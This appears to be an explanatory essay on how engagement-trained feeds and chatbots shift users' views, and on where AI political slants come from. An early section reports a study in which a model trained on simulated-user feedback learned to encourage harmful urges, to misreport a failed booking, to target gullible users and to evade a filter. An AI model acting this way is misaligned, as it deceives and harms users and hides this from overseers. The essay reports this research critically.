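Flattery can also arise when the model that scores answers mispredicts which ones raters would choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked at superficial features of answers, including excessive agreement, padding and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained scoring models but −0.12 with those of people. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to flatter even if flattery changed nobody's mind and people mildly disliked it.

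### Language models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn harmful ways of getting good feedback. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave it something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations before the next round.

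| Conversation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
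| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more than three times as many as the Llama model.

The four cases are not equally good evidence that training rewards changing people. In the therapy and political conversations, the model only had to go along with what users already wanted or believed. In the booking conversations, it earned good feedback by giving users a false belief. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because users started out unsure and the model's influence on their choice affected their later ratings. But Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, since the simulated users who made the harmful choice went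 on to have a good time.

Not all users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge, so in a further test of the therapy conversations only 2% of the simulated users did. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving appropriate advice to the rest. An average over all users could easily miss this, even if the effect on the 2% was severe.

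Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the training, and no change for the model that targeted the 2%. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, improved scores on those tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another language model read the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful before training. In the booking case, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to nudge people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to catch that, and a real user might take it for ordinary concern.

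Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers had not trained the model on its reasoning. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

The experiments provide little support for the theorem about long horizons. Most of the training used horizons of only one or two steps. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They blame their training method, and better methods might give a different result.

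The largest gap in the evidence is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model could learn to target even a small minority of people who reward harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and others, in which real people rated answers to factual and coding questions. Preference training led models to mislead those raters into giving incorrect feedback. The study is evidence that models can learn to create false beliefs in real people, but not that they learn to change people's values.

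### User feedback in real chatbots

Developers retrain chatbots on feedback from real users, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI as a sign that this can make chatbots sycophantic. Sycophancy is expected if the score rewards pleasing people, but it doesn't show that a model has learned to change them, because pleasing people as they are is easier.

Newer methods use more detailed feedback. *UPSHIFT* (2026) learns from follow-up messages in which users correct a chatbot or ask for something different, and it assumes that these messages are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying answer. The paper acknowledges that a user's goals may change during a conversation. However, its formula uses the same measure of satisfaction to compare the answers before and after the feedback, and it has no separate term for changes the first answer caused in what the user wanted.

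*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering" as a risk of personalisation but does not report a case of it. For example, a shopping assistant might gradually shift a customer's taste towards the products its owner wants to sell, then cite the customer's preferences as its reason for recommending them. So far, simulations provide the main evidence that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to change what people choose.

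### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Feeds have relied on users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have, and researchers have tested the feeds' effects on tens of thousands of real people. The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) had not changed significantly.

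In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 23,377 participants to test whether feeds act as echo chambers. For three months, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, reducing the share of such posts from about 54% to 36%. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

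Other experiments in the project had similar results. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes one in which people whose Facebook feeds had all reshared posts removed saw less political news, but their polarization did not change significantly. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effects among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), the newest of these studies, found that cutting about 70% of posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

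A finding of "no measurable effect" does not exclude a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is a little over half the size of the shifts that Jakesch and colleagues found with slanted autocomplete. Cunningham (2023) argues that claims of "no effect" in discussions of the first results were at best shorthand for no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size could matter on a platform that 231 million Americans used every month.

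The control groups' feeds were also unusual, because Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures to reduce the spread of falsehoods around the election. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique from the University of Technology Sydney, cites an estimate that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The experiment on untrustworthy sources therefore tested the effect of further reducing content that Meta had already reduced.

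Iyer also relays some of the researchers' explanations for the null results. Three months may be too short, and people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm. Politics also made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments mostly took something away from people who had already used ranked feeds, perhaps for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching a ranked feed on. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and some of these were assigned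 to the ranked feed.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
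| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Switching the ranked feed on moved people's views in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and within political content it favoured conservative posts. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later returned to a chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts, because it shows posts from accounts they follow.

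If Facebook works in a similar way, Guess and colleagues may have found no effect because the algorithm's influence on users persists after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches off a ranked feed would then miss that earlier influence.

The difference may have other explanations, because the two groups had chosen their original feeds themselves. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but people who seek out a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey didn't capture. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The result also covers only one platform in one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

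### Changing what the feed promotes

Another approach keeps the ranked feed but changes which posts it favours. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days with an ordinary feed, some participants saw far fewer of these posts for a week, while others saw more.

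People who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but that effect was gone by the survey after the experiment. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

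In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives among 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One alternative promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

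That effect is statistically significant but far smaller than any that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A platform may be able to produce a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people writing posts had no reason to adapt to a ranking used by a few thousand volunteers.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking left readers with a worse view of the other political side than posts from a chronological feed. The paper adds that ranking could also change attitudes indirectly, by rewarding people who write divisive posts. Such an effect on writers is hard to detect in any experiment that changes only some readers' feeds, because someone moved to a chronological feed for three months would still be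 reading posts by people who had learned what the algorithm promotes.

Shorter experiments can also miss slower effects on users. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes tests in which people chose up to five YouTube videos in one sitting. One recommender mostly offered videos that shared the political perspective of the last one watched, while another offered an equal mix. The choice of recommender had limited effects on polarization, but a single sitting is a poor test of the effects of years of recommendations.

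### Why an effect doesn't reveal what the algorithm learned

Experiments by Gauthier and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues show that the choice of posts in a feed can change people's views. They compared the effects of particular feeds but did not examine which policies would score best in training, so they do not show whether a training objective rewards influencing users.

X's algorithm could have shifted its users' views just by predicting which post each person would react to next. The posts it chose averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for those in the chronological feed. If conservative activists' posts attracted many reactions, the algorithm could have promoted them even if it took no account of how readers might change. The company could also have adjusted the ranking by hand.

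Null results can't settle the question either, because a system may never have acted on its incentive or may have changed its users before the experiment began.

Training rewards a system for changing users only if the change also leads them to react in ways that raise the system's score. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment changed participants' feelings towards the other party but had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they shared and liked posts. That gives little reason to think that making people hostile would raise the algorithm's score, though the week-long experiment may have been too short for an increase to appear. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, engagement and conservative views both rose, but more engaging posts could explain the rise in engagement even if nobody's opinions had changed.

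Williams and colleagues could attribute their model's behaviour to its training because they knew exactly what the score rewarded and tested the same model before and after training. A platform could run a similar test by training one version of its feed to maximise immediate reactions and another to maximise reactions over several months, then randomly assigning users to the two. If the second version had learned to change people in order to get more reactions later, it might at first show posts that got fewer clicks, as Bob's recommender does, and make up the difference once users' tastes had shifted. This test would miss influence that increases reactions immediately, such as clickbait.

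## Whose values the influence serves

People who ask ChatGPT or Claude about Xi Jinping in Chinese tend to get answers that are more favorable to the Chinese government than people who ask in English. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the difference comes from news in the training data that the Chinese state scripted. The Chinese-language answers resemble the government's views and, if they change anybody's mind, serve its interests. But two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, run the chatbots and are the ones that can retrain them.

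"Whose values does a chatbot's influence serve?" can mean whose values its answers resemble, who benefits from those answers, or who could change them. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a slant in the answers can come from the training text, the people who rate answers, the developer's written principles, the system prompt, the web pages a model looks up, or outside pressure on the developer.

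### Training text

Anyone who publishes on the web has a little control over the text that AI systems are trained on, and a government that controls its country's press has a lot. Developers choose which text to include, but the collections they choose from are far too large for anyone to read.

Companies don't reveal exactly what their models train on, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text. They compared its Chinese-language part with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12%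 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the copied text.

To isolate the effect of this material, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a model whose original training included little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones by topic and date. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other texts had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

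Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China without knowing which answer came from a question asked in Chinese. They judged that answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Another comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to praise the government more in the local language than in English.

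These findings do not establish how much scripted news affects ChatGPT, because extra training on a small model only approximates how a large company trains its models. People who write in a country's language may also think better of its government for reasons unrelated to censorship. The best response to that objection is that the matched news, which covered the same events in the same language, had less effect.

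Waight and colleagues believe that governments have influenced chatbots mostly by accident so far, while trying to influence their own citizens. But governments now have a reason to do it on purpose. State media often publish for free, while many private newspapers have made their articles harder to access.

Training text can also shift a model's politics on questions the text doesn't discuss. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a test of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The original model chose the left-leaning of two options 70% of the time. This fell to 42% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics material and rose to 86% after fine-tuning on left-leaning material. A bank that fine-tuned a model on its own economic reports could shift the model's politics without meaning to.

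### The people who rate answers

In preference training, the developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides what to do when they disagree.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate how the choice of raters affects a model. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers from the same pool, all to questions related to gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings rather than men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 points.

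How the developer combined the ratings mattered more. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, and keeping all their ratings reduced toxic output about 53% more than following the majority did. Even a company with a perfectly representative panel could lose the minority's view when it combines the ratings. But the experiment covered tone and offensiveness, so it is weak evidence about whether raters pass on their opinions on tax or abortion.

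Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that chatbots favour particular countries because of the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They compared seven small chat models with the text predictors that their developers had built them from. They gave the models descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and had them choose which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen changed the most. The text predictor was roughly neutral about China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

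Six of the seven models moved towards the side of the country or region where they were made, but seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The comparison also can't separate the raters' influence from the company's, because this stage of training includes example answers and rules that the company writes.

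These results seem to contradict those of Waight and colleagues, but both could be right. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that text predictors may have slants that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Waight and colleagues asked open questions, mostly in Chinese. After training their copies of Llama on the news, they also gave them standard chatbot training in English, and the slant remained.

The model that predicts raters' choices also has some values that don't come from the raters. Developers usually build these scoring models from existing language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that they keep some of the original models' preferences. One developer had trained two scoring models on the same human choices, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers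 to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version ranked variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version ranked variations of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of models. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank as they added human comparisons, and roughly 100,000 were needed to offset it. When they started from Qwen, that many comparisons did not close the gap. A small company that builds on a free model may therefore pass on values that neither its raters nor its managers chose.

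Inherited preferences could also help explain why scoring models tend to lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every ordinary scoring model tested gave left-leaning statements higher scores. So did 11 of the 12 models that researchers had trained to recognise true statements, even after the researchers removed explicitly political material from the training data. If nobody rated a political statement for this training, raters' political opinions are unlikely to explain the lean, unless the models had picked it up earlier.

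### Written principles

Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges answers against a list of principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. Ali and colleagues object that this settles disagreements in advance, in favour of whoever wrote the list. The developer almost completely controls any lean that comes from the list, but people can read and criticise the principles if the company publishes them.

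Outsiders can't easily measure what the principles do, because a company usually changes its data and training methods at the same time. A clean test would train two copies of a model that differ in a single principle. The nearest thing to evidence from finished products is Teuken, a German model whose developers set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models and found Teuken's answers in French and Spanish unusually progressive. The cause may be the developers' stated aim or the European text they trained it on.

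### The system prompt: an audit of Grok

System prompts are much easier to test, because a researcher can delete one instruction and leave the rest unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", a feature on X that asks the company's chatbot, Grok, for background on a post. X writes the instructions and has published them, so the researchers could give Grok the same ones.

The researchers used 78 posts about abortion from 2016 that were still online, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok searched X and the web and returned three one-sentence claims about each post. They repeated this five times per post, which gave 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

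When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the difference in support the support bias:

support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

Grok backed up pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts (estimate 0.24, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.38). On a similar measure of how often Grok contradicted posts, the difference also favoured the pro-life side, but it was only 0.04 (interval 0.01 to 0.08).

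The support bias alone doesn't prove that X's instructions are slanted, because the pro-life posts might have made more claims that Grok could find evidence for. To check, the researchers removed each of the four guidelines in turn and ran the same posts again. The guideline about sticking to relevant context made more of the claims neutral, while the one about citing scientific studies made fewer of them neutral. Only one guideline significantly increased the bias, an instruction to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects.) Including this guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, neither measure differed significantly from zero.

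The instruction doesn't mention abortion or tell Grok to take a side. Grok had presumably learned in training to associate "based" views, or challenges to the mainstream, with conservative positions. If so, the system prompt and the training together caused the bias, and the same instruction might have had little effect on another company's model. The audit also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted this result, since someone could have written the instruction only to prevent dull or evasive answers.

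The audit covers one topic, and the same guideline might have the opposite effect on another topic, or none. Grok may also treat posts from 2016 differently from current ones, which use other arguments and refer to newer laws. The interval for the support bias is wide, and one AI model did all the classifying. The researchers reproduced the feature outside X, so they didn't observe what users of the app saw, and they didn't test whether Grok's explanations changed any reader's mind. Still, the removal test is unusually direct evidence of where a lean comes from, and it suggests that X could remove most of this lean by deleting one sentence.

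### Retrieved pages and election questions

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, which gives the search provider and whoever wrote the top-ranked pages some control over the answers. The Grok audit can't isolate their effect, because search was on throughout. The guideline about mainstream narratives may have worked partly by changing what Grok searched for. A better test would give one model the same questions with different sets of pages and compare the answers.

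This matters most in elections, because the facts are recent and often local, and a model may know little about a school board candidate beyond what it finds by searching. The day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The article cites a Pew survey from earlier that year in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them.

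A chatbot that gives everyone the wrong registration deadline may keep people from voting, but it hurts one party more than another only if that party's supporters are more likely to ask or to miss the deadline. A recommendation, by contrast, favours someone by definition. The voter in the Philadelphia Inquirer's story could check who wrote the guides Claude linked to, but the links don't show which guides Claude left out, or how much of its advice came from the guides and how much from its training.

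Which chatbot a voter uses may also matter. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports on an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya handled political questions very differently, and some showed clearer partisan slants than others. A voter who consults only one of them cannot easily tell a slant from a fact about the candidates.

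### Owners, customers and governments

Companies also respond to pressure. Waight and colleagues mention that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and that xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a specific political topic. These cases show that customers can get a product changed and that someone inside a company can change one quickly. Both cases became public, so they don't show how often pressure works unnoticed.

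Comparing countries is a rough way to look for the influence of governments and national cultures. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning politics or opinions. In a new conversation, each model then judged how positive its own description was. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than giving a political questionnaire, but some of the differences may come from how models judge descriptions rather than how they write them.

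American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders. The language of the question and the origin of the model each affected the answers, so training text in different languages can't fully explain the differences.

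Companies from the same country differed as well. Google's Gemini was more favourable than Grok to people associated with equality and environmental causes, and less favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. All were 2024 models, which the companies have since replaced. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia, and Alibaba's to the United States and Europe. Both companies answer to the same government, but Baidu aims its model at Chinese users, while Alibaba seems to want international ones. This may explain some of the difference, though Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes.

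Newer tests suggest a weaker link between a model and its home country. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate economic and security policies, randomly telling them that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies much lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, mostly didn't. But when Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, DeepSeek rated policies supported by China or Russia much lower too. Since such a small change to the question can change the result, a single test doesn't reliably show which country a model favors.

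*PowerBench* (2026) found no link between a developer's country and its model's responses on a different task. It measured how 24 models responded to requests that would shift power from one country to another. American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction on every type of request, although the researchers had expected them to favour their developers' countries. A model can evidently describe politicians much as its home country's press does without helping that country more than others.

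### Writing that becomes more Western

An AI system's lean can also affect how people express themselves on non-political subjects. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, a celebrity they admired and a festival they celebrated, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI help, and the others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

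With the tool's suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, both in what they wrote about, including which foods they named, and in how they wrote. They described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider would, with less of the detail that would mean something to another Indian. Both groups worked faster with the tool, but the Americans sped up more, probably because they had to correct its suggestions less.

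GPT-4o's only instructions were to keep its completions short, so this lean came from an ordinary model, unlike the lean in most autocomplete experiments on political opinions. But the groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI, and everyone wrote in English for researchers at an American university. An Indian writing to a cousin might ignore such suggestions, and a person who describes Diwali for outsiders may still value it as much as before.

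### Resemblance, gain and control

The clearest cases have different answers to the questions of whom an output resembles, who gains from it and who could change it:

| Case | Whose values or habits it resembles | Who could gain | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about China in Chinese | The Chinese government's | The Chinese government | The companies that train the models |
| Grok's explanations of abortion posts | Abortion opponents' | Abortion opponents, if readers are persuaded | X, by editing its instructions |
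| Autocomplete for Indian writers | Americans' | American users, who save more time | The model's developer or the app's |

People who benefit from an AI system's lean didn't necessarily cause it. As far as anyone knows, American anti-abortion groups have no say over Grok's instructions, and American office workers did not ask for Indian emails to sound like theirs. Sharing a group's opinions is also weak evidence that a chatbot benefits that group. A chatbot that agrees with young liberals might still work against their interests, for example by recommending products that earn its owner money.

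In every row, though, the developer could change the output. Governments, raters and writers of web pages contribute to a model's lean, but the developer can filter the text, recruit other raters or add an instruction. Users have much less control, especially in writing tools. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people can tell a chatbot what they want but usually can't adjust the model behind an autocomplete feature.

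### How much power a few companies have

One view is that this gives a handful of companies unusual power over public opinion. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and the Grok audit suggests that a single sentence can shift a product's answers on a major moral question. A newspaper owner who wants a new editorial line has to persuade or replace journalists, some of whom may object in public, whereas an AI company needs only one employee to change a system prompt. Buyl and colleagues warn that where one or a few models dominate, the available writing could drift overall towards those models' politics.

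The opposing view is that competition keeps this power in check. Buyl and colleagues found that the models they compared differed a good deal, and they regard that variety as potentially healthy for democracy. People also choose between models on political grounds, as Törnberg and colleagues found with Republicans and Grok. A company whose chatbot lectures its customers may lose them, and Google's retreat over Gemini's images suggests that companies take this risk seriously. This power may also be smaller than it looks, since eight weeks of secret persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment barely changed opinions about basic income.

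Competition works best against slants that people notice and dislike. But most people in the autocomplete experiments thought slanted suggestions were balanced, and people who like a slant have no reason to leave. Users who switch may find much the same slant elsewhere. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar opinions and editing biases across models from different companies, perhaps because the companies train on much of the same text. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which the preferences of 21 leading models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries. Switching chatbots also doesn't change the summaries and writing tools built into search engines and email programs.

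On this evidence, a few companies have a great deal of power over what their systems say, but it is uncertain how much power they have over what people believe. Competition probably discourages them from using that power crudely, for instance to promote a party by name. It does much less to prevent a mild bias that rivals share or that users can't see. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to one sentence in its instructions because X publishes them. If a company kept its instructions secret, outsiders could still measure bias in the answers, but they would have to guess whether it came from the instructions, the training or the web pages the model had found.

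## Whether an AI system can be neutral

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no developer can fully achieve this, although some systems come closer than others. Neutrality generally means not favouring one side of a contested question, but there are several ways to test for this, and the same answer can pass one and fail another.

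### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether schools should require children to have the measles vaccine. The argument that no reply can be neutral has five steps:

1. Every answer includes some points, leaves out others and puts them in some order. The chatbot could begin with outbreaks in schools or with parents' right to decide.
2. The choice and order of points can change what people believe, value or choose.
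3. Any rule for choosing and ordering points depends on a judgment about what matters. A rule that puts health risks first gives health priority over parents' freedom.
4. Refusing to answer is also a choice. It leaves the father with the opinion he already had, or sends him to another source.
5. A chatbot therefore can't avoid affecting people, and its developer can't choose between the possible effects without relying on some values.

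An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the second step: their search summaries shifted attitudes just by selecting from information already on the page. However, Aldahoul and colleagues found no measurable effect from a chatbot that presented both sides.

A developer might try to avoid the third step by randomizing which case each user sees first. If half of users saw the case for the requirement first and half saw the case against it first, the order would affect individuals without shifting the population toward either side. However, someone would still have to decide which points go into each case.

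Fisher and colleagues add reasons from philosophy and political science to doubt that an AI system can be neutral. Moderate views are a political position too, so a centrist answer isn't neutral. Inaction tends to help whichever side is already stronger, as when a country stays out of a war between unequal opponents. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. There are also technical obstacles. Training text and human raters introduce biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give slanted individual answers.

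Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This point is weaker, because researchers can estimate the consequences of an answer by comparing people who read it with people who didn't, even if some uncertainty remains. They allow that one narrow kind of neutrality may be possible, in which political principles don't assume that any one idea of a good life is better than the others. This kind would still rest on values such as tolerance, so it would be neutral only among people who accept those values.

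### The debate about choice design

In 2003, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about everyday choices, which they developed in their book *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and people tend to take more of what they see first, so any order affects what they choose. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that the manager may as well choose the arrangement that makes customers better off, as long as they can still take whatever they like.

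Critics such as the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that some influence is inevitable, but argue that deliberately exploiting people's biases still threatens their control over their own decisions. By this reasoning, a company that instructed its chatbot to talk parents out of vaccinating their children couldn't defend itself by saying that every answer influences somebody.

The critics' reply doesn't make unplanned influence harmless. A lean that nobody intended can change as many minds as a deliberate one.

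The impossibility argument shows that no widely used system is free of effects or values, but systems can still differ in how much they steer people. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4o's ordinary summaries moved readers less than its deliberately liberal ones. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A developer can therefore try to make a system more neutral, but first has to decide what to measure.

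### Silence

The chatbot could decline to discuss the vaccine requirement. Users can easily understand a refusal, and it keeps the chatbot from writing anything slanted.

But the father may already believe something false, for example that the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no such link, and a chatbot that stays silent doesn't correct him. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusals can also keep people from learning about their legal rights, and that a chatbot that refuses only one side's questions is biased overall.

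A milder version is to offer a related fact instead of an answer. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and is told that the current share is 30%. The reply is factual, but it can sound like an endorsement of that share. If the chatbot told the father only that local schools already require the vaccine, he might take it the same way.

### Presenting all sides

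A chatbot could instead present the arguments for the school vaccine requirement (it prevents outbreaks and protects children too ill to be vaccinated) and against it (medical decisions belong to parents, and keeping a child out of school is a harsh penalty). Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

That vagueness becomes a problem when the father's question touches on autism. If the chatbot lists the supposed link as another argument against the requirement, it treats a false claim like a real disagreement about values. If it leaves the claim out or corrects it, it takes a side on the facts. It should take that side, but the developer then needs a rule for deciding which disagreements deserve balance.

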